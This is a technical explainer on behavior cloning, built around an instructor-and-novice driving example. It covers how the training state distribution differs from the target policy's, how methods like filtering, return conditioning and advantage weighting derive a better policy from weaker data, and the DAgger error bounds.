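# Behavior cloning an ideal policy from a weaker policy's data, and the state-distribution problem

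## Whose states and whose actions are in the training data

Behavior cloning (BC) trains a computer program to make decisions by copying another decision-maker. An engineer collects examples that each pair a situation with the action the decision-maker chose or would choose in it, then fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) cites a 1989 application to self-driving. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) names robotics and the distillation of language models as current uses. In distillation, a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

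Usually the engineer records an expert at work, so both the situations and the actions in the training data come from the expert. But they can come from different people. For example, a driving instructor might watch dashboard clips from a novice who drives on ordinary roads but never on the motorway. At each moment of each clip, the instructor notes what she would have done, and an engineer trains a program on the clips and the notes. The notes are all sound, but none of them covers motorway driving, so it is unclear whether the program will drive as the instructor does.

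### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually treat such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action and chance. A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the car, that means its position and speed, the road, the traffic and the destination. An *action* is what the driver does, such as braking or turning the wheel. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. One drive from door to door is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, H. A car that sets its steering and pedals ten times a second makes 12,000 decisions in twenty minutes, so H can be large even on a routine drive.

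Language models fit the same description. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026), the state is a problem plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Each step also earns a reward, a number that scores it, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π. Some papers use costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign. BC trains without the reward, which is used afterwards to measure how well the finished program drives.

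Three policies take part:

- The target policy, π*, is the one whose actions the program should reproduce. This is the instructor.
- The behavior policy, β, is the one that acted in the environment while the recorder ran. This is the novice.
- The learner, π̂, is the program that comes out of training.

Calling π* the ideal policy means only that it is the policy to copy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that π* is arbitrary and not assumed to be optimal. If it has flaws, a faithful copy will have them too. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, include rules of thumb and exact optimisation solvers among the possible experts, so the expert need not be a person.

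The remaining definition carries most of the weight. Suppose someone runs a policy π many times and writes down the state at every step. The share of all those steps that falls on a state s is π's *state visitation distribution*, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define as an average over the steps of an episode:

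d_π(s) = (1/H) × ( Pr(s₁ = s) + Pr(s₂ = s) + … + Pr(s_H = s) )

If the instructor spends 40 percent of her driving time on the motorway, d_π* puts a weight of 0.4 on motorway states, while the novice's distribution, d_β, puts none there. Ross and colleagues note that when a system is complex and its workings are not fully known, one cannot calculate d_π and can only sample from it by running the policy. The clips are all sampled from d_β, and the engineer may have no way to sample from d_π*.

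### The loss as an average over states

BC chooses the learner that makes this quantity small:

L_μ(π̂) = the average, over states s drawn from μ, of ℓ( π̂(s), π*(s) )

The function ℓ measures how far the learner's action is from the target's, and μ is the distribution of the training states. For a steering angle, ℓ might be the squared difference. If ℓ is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree, L_μ is the *imitation error* ε, the probability that the learner's action differs from the target's at a state drawn from μ. In practice, the engineer approximates the average over μ by averaging over the recorded pairs.

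An imitation error can therefore be interpreted only if we know μ, the distribution of states over which it is averaged. Suppose the program disagrees with the instructor 1 percent of the time on ordinary roads and 50 percent of the time on motorways, and that the instructor and the novice encounter the same distribution of states on ordinary roads. Over the novice's states, which are all on ordinary roads, the error is 1 percent. Over the instructor's states, 40 percent of which are on motorways, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 50, or 20.6 percent. The usual test on held-out data does not reveal this higher error, because the held-out clips come from the same novice and give 1 percent again.

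The training procedure also doesn't depend on who was driving. Gawas and colleagues describe how BC treats each state-action pair as a separate example, so the drives become an unordered collection of pairs. The same code runs on the instructor's own drives and on the novice's annotated clips, and the loss can be the same for both.

### Who reached the states, and who supplied the labels

In the loss above, the states come from μ, and the target's action in each state, called the label, appears in ℓ. A recorded demonstration supplies both. Viano and colleagues define offline imitation learning with a dataset of expert trajectories, so both the states and the actions come from the expert's distribution. "Expert data" is a natural name for such a dataset, but it is misleading for the novice's clips, where only the labels come from the expert.

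With the labels always coming from the target, three sources of states are possible:

| Who reached the states | Whose actions are the labels | μ | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, π* (ordinary BC) | The target's | d_π* | The engineer records the instructor's own drives |
| The learner, π̂ (DAgger) | The target's | d_π̂, for a series of learners | The program drives and the instructor notes what she would have done |
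| The behavior policy, β | The target's | d_β | The instructor annotates clips of the novice |

Ross and colleagues introduced the algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it begins with ordinary BC on the expert's drives. The resulting program then drives, and the expert provides the right action for each state the program reached. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the dataset, retrains the program on all the data, and repeats the process. Language-model researchers use a similar method called on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a stronger teacher model provides supervision at each point in that text.

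In both DAgger and the annotated clips, the instructor labels someone else's driving. In DAgger, the states come from the program being trained, so they change as the program changes. If the program starts driving on the motorway in the third round, the instructor labels motorway states in that round. The annotated clips show a novice's driving, which doesn't depend on what the program does.

The car in the clip never carries out the instructor's advice. When she pauses the clip and writes "change lanes now", the next frame still shows what happened after the novice stayed in the lane, so even good labels leave the clip's history as the novice made it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse case for text, in which a student model adds a new word to a passage the teacher wrote and the passage is still the teacher's. The survey also distinguishes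 the source of the states from whether learning is *offline*, which means learning from a fixed collection. The instructor's own recorded drives and the novice's annotated clips are both offline, but they differ in μ.

One could also train on the novice's states with the novice's own actions as labels. This is ordinary BC of the novice, and it produces a program that avoids motorways.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a slightly wider version of the third case. The expert labels states from an arbitrary distribution, which need not come from any policy. Such data can come from a weak driver, but it can also arise when a good expert's recordings break off early, or when cameras in different rooms run at different rates, so that the expert appears too often in one room and too rarely in another.

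### Two mismatches

*Covariate shift* is the statistical term for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the correct output for each input stays the same. In the driving example, the mix of states differs between the clips and the road, but the instructor's advice for a given state is the same. Seo and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from two problems that the example does not involve, which are a change in how the environment responds to actions (the same car on ice, say) and errors in the expert's labels.

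Two different shifts go by the name, though, and only one of them occurs in ordinary BC.

**The behavior policy's states differ from the target's.** This mismatch between d_β and d_π* exists before any training takes place, even if the learner makes no mistakes. Suppose the novice drives past the motorway slip road every morning, and each time the instructor writes "take it". The program learns this correctly. On its first drive it takes the slip road, as the instructor would, and a few seconds later this correct action has put it in a kind of state that no clip contains.

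**The learner's states differ from the target's once the learner errs.** Suppose the engineer has recordings of the instructor's own drives, including those on the motorway. If the program drifts slightly towards the verge, it has no example of how to steer back, because the instructor never drifts. Its next error is therefore more likely than its first. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which errors feed back especially directly. In recorded driving, the previous action almost always predicts the present one, so a program can score well by repeating its last action. When it brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and it keeps braking, even though its error on held-out data is low.

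In BC, "covariate shift" without further comment generally means that the learner's errors lead it to states the expert rarely or never visited. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains it this way, and another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), calls covariate shift one of the primary obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies. Seo and colleagues' formal definition instead compares the distribution of the data with that of the expert.

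Perfect imitation on the training states removes the second mismatch in ordinary BC, but it may not do so with the novice's clips. Suppose an ordinary BC learner agrees with the target at every state the target can reach. Both begin from the same starting states and choose the same first action, so their second states have the same distribution. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so d_π̂ equals d_π* and the returns are equal. With the novice's clips, this argument fails at the first slip road. Agreement at every state in d_β determines the learner's behavior only in those states, and following the instructor's advice may take it to others, a problem that more clips from the same novice do not solve.

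The two are easy to confuse. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely read tutorial, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider the third case, in which a behavior policy visited the states and each is labeled with the optimal action. They bound the learner's expected number of mistakes by a constant plus H²ε, with ε measured on the behavior policy's states, and credit the result to Ross and colleagues. But the theorem of Ross and colleagues measures ε on the *expert's* states. The bound can fail when ε is measured on the behavior policy's states instead. In the slip-road example, ε can be zero on the clips while the program errs at every step of the motorway, so the number of mistakes grows with the length of the journey.

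There is some evidence from language models that errors collect at states left out of training. *CoRD* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, where the student supplies the states, and measures the distance between student and teacher. At the start of training, this distance is 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the teacher's passages as on the student's own, and on-policy distillation leaves most of that gap in place. This is DAgger's case, since the weaker policy that supplies the states is the learner itself. It still resembles the novice's clips, because a strong policy labels a weak policy's states while the strong policy's own states get little attention.

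The novice's clips can still be useful, and they are not always worse than the instructor's drives. A model trained on ordinary roads may learn a rule for keeping its distance that also works at motorway speed, in which case its error there is small even without motorway examples. Novices also drift towards the verge, so their clips, once annotated, show how the instructor would return to the middle of the lane. Her own faultless driving never shows this. A clumsy behavior policy can therefore create the first mismatch while reducing the second.

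The engineer ultimately cares about the *performance gap*, J(π*) − J(π̂), which is the return lost when the program drives instead of the instructor. Only the states the learner reaches when it drives count towards this gap. Spencer and colleagues give the simplest case, where each disagreement with the target lowers the return by one unit and nothing else affects it. The gap is then exactly H times the imitation error under d_π̂. With realistic rewards, a disagreement over the wipers barely lowers the return, while one over the brakes may end the journey.

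The engineer, however, has measured the error under d_β. To get from that error to the gap, one must go from the novice's states to the instructor's, then from the instructor's to the program's, and then convert disagreements into lost reward. Ordinary BC doesn't need the first step, but its losses can still grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case. How much one can infer about the learner's return from a low loss on the behavior policy's states depends heavily on how much rarer the target's usual states are under β, which theorists express as a coverage ratio.

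## How an ideal policy is derived from a weaker policy's data

In the driving example, an instructor watched the clips and wrote down what she would have done. Often there is no instructor, and the engineer has only the novice's drives, with the novice's actions and each drive's return. BC needs a target policy to copy, so to get a program that drives better than the novice, the engineer has to derive a better policy from this data.

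There are four usual ways to do this:

- Relabeling: an expert or a program writes a new action for each recorded state.
- Top-fraction BC: the engineer discards all but the drives with the highest returns and clones those.
- Return conditioning: the program learns to predict the novice's action from the state and the return that followed, and the engineer then requests a high return.
- Advantage weighting: the program clones every drive, but actions that seem better than the novice's average count for more.

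*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) treats filtering, conditioning and weighting as one family of methods that turn reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) into a form of imitation. Those methods only change how often the derived policy takes each of the novice's actions, so an exact copy of that policy never reaches a state that the novice had no chance of reaching. Relabeling can introduce an action that the novice never takes, and it can therefore lead to such a state, as the instructor's advice to take the slip road does.

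### Relabeling the recorded states

A planner can relabel the novice's data, as the instructor does with her clips, if it has a model of the environment, such as a simulator. It starts from a recorded state, tries many sequences of actions in the model and returns the first action of the best sequence. The engineer stores that action as the label in place of the novice's.

The search may pass through thousands of motorway states inside the model, but it adds a label to the training set only for the state where it began. So better planning improves the labels, but μ is still d_β.

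When no model is available, a learned estimate of value can partly substitute for one. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then driving as the novice does, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the novice's actions. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the novice's usual choice. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, point out that a dataset typically holds one action per state, which teaches a program little about how a better action would differ. They clone the behavior policy, draw extra actions from the clone at every recorded state, and score them with the estimated advantage, which adds actions to the dataset but no new states. Performance stopped improving after about seven extra actions per state.

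*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that the value estimates used as scores tend to be too high for actions outside the data, so methods that rely on them usually keep the new policy close to β.

### Keeping the best drives

Top-fraction BC runs ordinary BC on only the fraction ρ of drives with the highest returns, so it needs no value estimate. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it with ρ at 10 percent on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. D4RL scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Over nine datasets of walking and running robots, the filtered clones averaged 78.2, against 38.7 for BC on all the data. Most of the gain came on recordings that mix policies of different quality. Filtering raised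 the average from 47.7 to 104.6 on one group of these datasets and from 14.6 to 69.4 on another, but only from 53.9 to 60.8 on recordings of a single mediocre policy.

Filtering can't help when every recording is bad. Emmons and colleagues measured a score of 2.6 with filtering and 2.9 without it on data from random policies. Filtering can also throw away good data. In one of their simulated kitchen datasets, every demonstration completes all the tasks. Cloning the top tenth of that dataset scored 4, while cloning all of it scored 65, probably because filtering left too few demonstrations.

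Filtering removes whole drives, so it changes the mix of states as well as the mix of actions. If the novice's slow drives are the ones that went through the old town, most old-town states disappear with them. The derived policy is then the novice's behavior on the drives that remain:

π_ρ(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(return ≥ cutoff | s, a) / P(return ≥ cutoff | s)

If every drive starts in the same place, the environment is deterministic and the state includes the time step, then the remaining states exactly match those that π_ρ visits, by the same argument as for ordinary BC.

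When chance affects how drives rank, the kept drives no longer match the conditions the program will face. Suppose a traffic jam holds up half of all drives, whatever the driver does, and no jammed drive ranks in the top tenth. The kept drives then contain no jams, but the program will meet one on half of its drives. Starting points cause a similar bias, because a drive that begins two streets from its destination ranks high however badly the novice drives. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) describes this bias for methods that weight whole trajectories by return. Its remedy is to subtract the return the behavior policy would be expected to earn from the same start.

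For the same reason, the analysis of top-fraction BC in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) needs a separate assumption that limits how much more often π_ρ may visit a state than the kept drives do.

### Requesting a high return

Return conditioning trains the model on every drive, with the drive's return as an extra input. When the model is in use, the engineer supplies the return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 sequence model that also takes in the preceding states, actions and returns.

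With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training recovers P(a | s, g), the probability that the novice took action a, given that he was in state s and the drive earned return g. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(a | s, g) = P(a, g | s) / P(g | s)

For the novice to take a and then earn g, he must first choose a, which has probability β(a | s), and the return must then come out as g, which has probability P(g | s, a). Multiplying the two gives the numerator, so the cloned policy is

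π_g(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

In line with Bayes' rule, the program starts from the weaker policy's action probabilities and raises the probability of each action that makes the requested return more likely than it usually is from that state.

Suppose the novice takes the ring road at one junction on 10 percent of drives and goes through town on the rest. He arrives on time on 80 percent of ring-road drives and 20 percent of town drives. A drive earns 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. Overall, he is on time on 26 percent of drives (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). A program asked for a return of 1 takes the ring road with probability 0.08 / 0.26, about 31 percent, and arrives on time 38 percent of the time. This is better than the novice but worse than always taking the ring road, which would give 80 percent. The formula still includes the novice's preference for the town through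 β(a | s). Top-fraction BC with its cutoff at 1 also takes the ring road 31 percent of the time.

Every drive contributes all its states to the loss, so the states are still distributed as d_β. But each state appears only with returns that followed it. If no drive through the old town earned a high return, the data contains no example of what to do there when someone requests a high return.

Conditioning often behaves like a filter. Emmons and colleagues trained a conditioned program on recordings from one mediocre policy and one expert. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The program reproduced one policy or the other and nothing in between. Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, the return only identifies which recordings were good, and a filter does that more simply. In their tests, top-fraction BC beat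 the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, with an average of 78.2 against 75.4. On two robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 89 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the Decision Transformer. The margins were small, but top-fraction BC also trained about three times faster.

### Weighting actions by advantage

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the quantity they want to increase, J(π) − J(β). It is proportional to the average advantage of π's actions over the states that π visits. Nobody can sample those states without running π, so they average over d_β instead. This is a good approximation only while π stays close to β, and they therefore limit the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities on β's states. The best policy under that limit is

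π*(a | s) = β(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum over actions of β(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / λ). The temperature λ sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. The formula has the same form as the one from Bayes' rule. The exponential takes the place of P(g | s, a), and Z(s) takes the place of P(g | s), which is likewise the novice's average of the weight over his actions.

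At the junction, the ring road has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.26 = 0.54, and the town has an advantage of −0.06. The derived policy takes the ring road 17 percent of the time when λ is 1, 69 percent when λ is 0.2, and 98 percent when λ is 0.1. A lower temperature moves the policy further from the novice, so the states it visits may also differ more from the novice's.

Frans and colleagues prove more generally that a policy of this form is at least as good as β for any non-negative weight that rises with the advantage. The proof applies to the exact derived policy, with exact advantages in every state. A network fitted to β's data approximates that policy well only in states where there is enough data.

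The program learns π* by ordinary cloning, with each recorded pair weighted by exp(A / λ). Peng and colleagues cap the weights because a few can grow large enough to disrupt training. Their loss also omits the factor 1/Z(s), which has a small effect on how much each state counts. As *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) explains, the exponential sets the relative weights of actions within one state, and the normalizing factor can differ between states. Without that factor, state s counts in proportion to d_β(s) × Z(s). With λ at 0.2, Z is about 2.2 at the junction and 1 on a stretch of road where every action is equally good, so the junction counts for about twice as much as its frequency implies. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws training pairs from the weighted distribution with a single normalizing constant for the whole dataset, which shifts the state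 weights in the same way. This shift favors states where a better action is available, but it doesn't reproduce how often π* would visit each state.

| Method | What multiplies β(a given s) | States in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Nothing; a new label replaces the novice's action | d_β |
| Top-fraction BC | Probability that the return reaches the cutoff after a | The states on the kept drives |
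| Return conditioning | Probability of the requested return after a | d_β |
| Advantage weighting | exp(A / λ) | d_β, or d_β × Z(s) without the normalizing factor |

Even a policy that takes only actions the novice sometimes takes can visit very different states from the novice. If the novice makes the right choice with probability 0.1 at each of five junctions, he reaches the end of the best route once in 100,000 drives, while a policy that always chooses correctly reaches it every time.

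A policy can also be conditioned on the advantage instead of the return. Zhou and Levine identify two problems with this. First, a policy conditioned on an advantage of 2 learns to avoid actions with an advantage of 3 as well as those with an advantage of 1. Second, the requested advantage may have little effect on the policy's actions. On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, changing it altered the actions less than half as much as random sampling noise did. To address these problems, Zhou and Levine use the difference between a policy conditioned on a high advantage and one conditioned on a low advantage to push actions towards higher values.

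### When return conditioning finds a good policy

Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it tests the derived policy itself. Let f(s) be the return that the engineer requests in state s, with every reward between 0 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from each starting state, at least a share α of the behavior policy's episodes earn exactly the requested return.
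- Near-determinism: for each state and action there is one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most δ.
- Consistency: after each step, the requested return falls by the reward just received.

Then

average requested return − J(π_f) ≤ δ × (1/α + 2) × H²

When outcomes involve no chance, δ is 0 and the program earns the return the engineer requests. If the engineer requests the best possible return from each starting state, the program is optimal, even if β earned that return only rarely. Even a little chance weakens the guarantee, especially over many decisions. For δ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 decisions, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. For 100 decisions, the bound is 120, which is more than the largest possible return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends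 the analysis to continuous rewards, where the return earned almost never matches the requested return exactly.

A program given a high target reward may copy lucky actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example with a single decision. With their small probability set to 0.01, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The behavior policy chooses each half the time. Only the gamble produces a reward of 1, so a program given a target of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. In this example, the engineer can get the safe action by setting the target to 0.99.

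In a second example, no requested return yields a good policy. A good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01, but the behavior policy chooses the good action only 1 percent of the time. The two actions then account for equal numbers of successes, since 0.01 × 0.99 equals 0.99 × 0.01. A program asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. Requesting 0, the only other return in the data, does worse. Top-fraction BC with its cutoff at 1 fails in the same way as requesting 1. Advantage weighting compares average returns, so with exact advantages and λ = 0.1 it picks the good action more than 99 percent of the time.

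**Rare successes.** Even in a deterministic environment, the necessary data can be too scarce to collect. In another of their examples, the first decision leads to one of two roads, and on either road the first mistake ends all further earnings. On the better road, each correct action earns 1, but the behavior policy is correct only one time in ten. On the worse road, each correct action earns 0.5, and the behavior policy is correct half the time.

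A return of k requires k correct actions on the better road, so its probability shrinks as 0.1^k. On the worse road it requires 2k correct actions, so its probability shrinks as 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. Any whole-number return below H/2 is therefore more likely on the worse road, and requesting it favors that road. Only a return above H/2 identifies the better road, and the behavior policy earns a given return that high at most once in 10^(H/2) episodes. With 20 decisions, that is at most once in ten billion episodes. *Dynamic programming*, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, requires only enough examples of each individual step.

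The problem also appeared with trained neural networks. Their training data recorded a point wandering randomly across a plane, with a reward of 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal region, so hardly any recording had a positive return, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to earn one.

**Joining parts of different drives.** Their last example can be restated in terms of driving. On some recorded drives the novice starts at home, reaches a bridge half the time and then always turns the wrong way, so these drives earn 0. The other drives start at a depot, reach the bridge, turn the right way and earn 1. Together they show how to get from home to the destination. But no drive from home earned 1, so the data doesn't show what to do when 1 is requested at home. If 0 is requested instead,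 the program reaches the bridge half the time. Under the consistency rule the request is still 0 there, so the program copies the wrong turn. Top-fraction BC does no better, because it keeps only the depot drives and has no example of leaving home.

In a simulated version, a small return-conditioned network joined the two halves almost as well as dynamic programming did. It followed the most common behavior until it reached a state from which the recordings led to the goal. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a third group of recordings that started off in another direction, the network failed.

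### Conditioning on a goal

A program can also learn from the place a drive reached instead of the return it earned. If a novice sets out for school but ends up at the station, the drive can be relabeled as an example of how to reach the station. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues find that cloning such relabeled drives does not necessarily improve the policy.

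Bayes' rule again gives the cloned policy as β(a | s) multiplied by a weight for how likely the action is to lead to the goal. This policy always does at least as well as β at reaching that goal. But β is the novice's average behavior over drives towards every goal, and he may already have driven better than this average when he was heading for the station. Cloning mixes in his habits from other trips before it reweights them. In a problem with one state and two goals, the cloned policy earned about 13 percent less reward than the policies that had produced the data. Repeating the procedure on new data can make the policy worse each time, and a larger network or dataset doesn't fix this, because the problem is the distribution that the program is fitting.

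Their correction trains a second clone on all the drives without the goal. It divides the first clone's action probabilities by the second's, which leaves only the weight, and applies that weight to the original policy for the goal. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median gain was only 3 percent. It rose to 149 percent when they skewed the actions in the data and 62 percent when they skewed the goals. They suspect that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are spread almost evenly. If the behavior policy only ever pursued one goal, there is nothing to average, so this problem doesn't arise.

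### Attempts to repair return conditioning

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the consistency rule. In each state, their program sets the target return to the highest return that any recorded episode earned from that state onward. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that obeys the rule.

In the bridge example, the program would still request 0 at home, because no higher return ever followed. At the bridge it would request 1 and turn the right way, so it would arrive on half its drives instead of none. A version that looks several steps ahead can close the rest of the gap, and with enough steps it can provably find the best policy the data support. But the improvement doesn't hold in general when chance affects the rewards. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, the highest recorded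 return is 1, so this rule gambles every time.

On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets, the new rule raised a simple network's summed score to 602, from between 491 and 524 depending on the fixed request. It barely helped on medium-sized AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of several recorded routes, and the best score was 0.5 out of 100. Emmons and colleagues had scored 58 and 67 on two medium-sized AntMaze datasets by conditioning on the goal's position, which suggests that the return is a poor way to specify a destination. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also conditions on the goal, and tries to make the policy able to combine routes by maximizing the estimated probability of reaching that goal.

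Wachi and colleagues leave the cloned policy unchanged and adjust the targets it is given. Their policies take a target for accumulated safety cost as well as one for reward. The actual safety cost exceeded its target on some tasks and fell well below it on others. The researchers model how achieved returns depend on the requested ones and tune the targets through cautious trials in the real environment, so the method is no longer purely offline.

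Liu and colleagues' guarantee for a program trained on a finite dataset still depends on the coverage of the behavior policy β. β must achieve the highest return from each relevant state in at least a fixed share of episodes, and the derived policy may visit no state more than a fixed multiple as often as β does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume the same kind of limit on state visits in their Theorem 2, which bounds the return lost when the network fits the derived policy imperfectly.

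## Error bounds when the expert or the learner supplies the states

Ordinary BC assumes that the training data are recordings of the instructor's own drives. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a drive of H decisions earns at most H, and the instructor always takes the same action in the same state. If the trained program disagrees with the instructor at a fraction ε of the states she reaches, the return it can lose depends on how long the effects of a single mistake last.

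### Error on the target's states

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the horizon. Their proof splits each drive at the program's first mistake. The blog post *How can we provide a theoretical analysis of the supervised learning method* gives the proof line by line.

If the instructor and the program drive identical cars in identical traffic, both cars are in the same state as long as the program chooses the same actions as the instructor. Let ε_t be the probability that the program disagrees with her at the state she reaches at step t. These H probabilities average ε, so they add up to Hε.

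1. To make its first mistake at step t, the program must still be in the same state as the instructor. The probability of a first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. The probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Hε.
3. Until the first mistake, both cars earn the same rewards. From then on, the program loses at most 1 per step. Its expected loss at step t is therefore at most Hε.
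4. Adding up the losses over all H steps gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H²ε

Line 1 of the proof uses the expert's state distribution, d_π*. The proof needs the error only at states the expert reaches, because the learner's first mistake must happen in one of them. It assumes nothing about how the learner behaves after that mistake and counts all the remaining reward as lost.

On the twenty-minute drive with 12,000 decisions, an error of one in 100,000 gives a bound of 1,440, or 12 percent of the largest possible return. An error of one in 12,000 gives a bound of 12,000, which guarantees nothing because it equals the largest possible return. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading H as the time over which one mistake can propagate, which is much shorter than the drive on most roads.

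Mistakes really can multiply in this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. It errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct. In use, it has only its own previous output to go on, and the expected number of mistakes over H items is

H/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε)

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors did not affect later steps. The same formula describes a sequence of zeros and ones in which one wrong item makes the next one wrong too, until a second error cancels the first.

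### Error on the learner's own states

Now suppose we know ε_own, the probability of a disagreement at the states the program itself reaches. Ross and colleagues bound the gap by letting the instructor take over the wheel at different times. Let J_t be the expected return when the program makes the first t decisions and the instructor makes the rest. Then J_0 is the instructor's return and J_H is the program's, so

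J(π*) − J(π̂) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H)

Take the difference J_{t−1} − J_t. In both drives the program makes the first t − 1 decisions, so both arrive at step t with the same distribution of states, which is the program's own. At step t the instructor decides in one drive and the program in the other, and afterwards the instructor drives both cars. If the two agree at step t, the difference is zero. If they disagree, it is at most u, the most return that one wrong action can cost when the instructor takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the H differences gives

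J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ u × H × ε_own

Here the learner's distribution, d_π̂, enters at every step, because the program has driven up to each handover.

Later papers call u the recoverability parameter. If the program drifts towards the verge and the instructor can steer back within five seconds, the mistake loses at most about 50 decisions' worth of reward. With u = 50 and an error of one in 100,000, the bound for the twenty-minute drive is 6, compared with 1,440 before. The two bounds measure error on different states, though, and a program that errs once in 100,000 states on the instructor's route may err far more often on the route it drives itself. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u is close to H and the new bound is no better than H²ε.

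For actions such as steering angles, where the size of an error matters, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for recoverability. The condition is that the expected return changes by at most u per unit of distance between two actions.

Spencer and colleagues describe a family of problems in which one state has zero loss and every other state adds a loss of 1 per step. The expert stays in the zero-loss state and knows the action that leads back if something displaces it. Even when a single correct action is enough to return, BC can lose on the order of H²ε, because the expert's recordings contain no example of returning. DAgger collects labels in the displaced states, so its loss is on the order of kHε when returning takes k steps. When there is no way back, both methods can lose on the order of H²ε.

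### The DAgger loop

Engineers can measure ε_own only once they have a program that can drive, and retraining the program changes the states it reaches. With a short horizon, they can train a separate policy for each step. In the procedure Bagnell describes, the policies already trained drive the first k − 1 steps, the teacher then takes over, and the engineer trains the policy for step k on what the teacher does there. Each policy is then used on the same distribution of states it was trained on. For a drive with 12,000 decisions, however, this would take 12,000 rounds.

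DAgger trains one policy for all steps by repeatedly driving, labeling and retraining. In the full algorithm of Ross and colleagues, the expert chooses the action at each step of round i with probability p_i, and the current learner chooses it otherwise. The expert labels every state visited, whoever chose the action, and the next learner trains on all the data so far. After K rounds, the engineer keeps the learner that does best in validation.

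Usually p₁ is 1, so the first round is ordinary BC. In the simplest version, p_i is 0 in every later round. Other schedules also work, as long as the average of the p_i tends to zero.

The guarantee follows from a property that theorists call *no regret*. Let L_i(π) be the loss of a policy π on the states from round i. A training procedure has no regret if

average of L_i(π̂_i) ≤ lowest average of L_i(π) for any single policy π + γ_K

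where both averages run over the K rounds and γ_K shrinks to zero as K grows. In the simplest version, learner π̂_i drove in round i, so L_i(π̂_i) is its loss on its own states. The left side is therefore an average of own-state losses, and at least one learner must do as well as the average. Write ε_K for the lowest average on the right, which is the loss of the best single policy on the states from all K rounds. Then one of the learners has

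ε_own ≤ ε_K + γ_K

Combined with the previous section's bound, this limits the gap to u × H × ε_K plus a constant, after a number of rounds proportional to uH, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes unlimited drives in each round. With only a few drives per round, the proof needs on the order of u²H² rounds.

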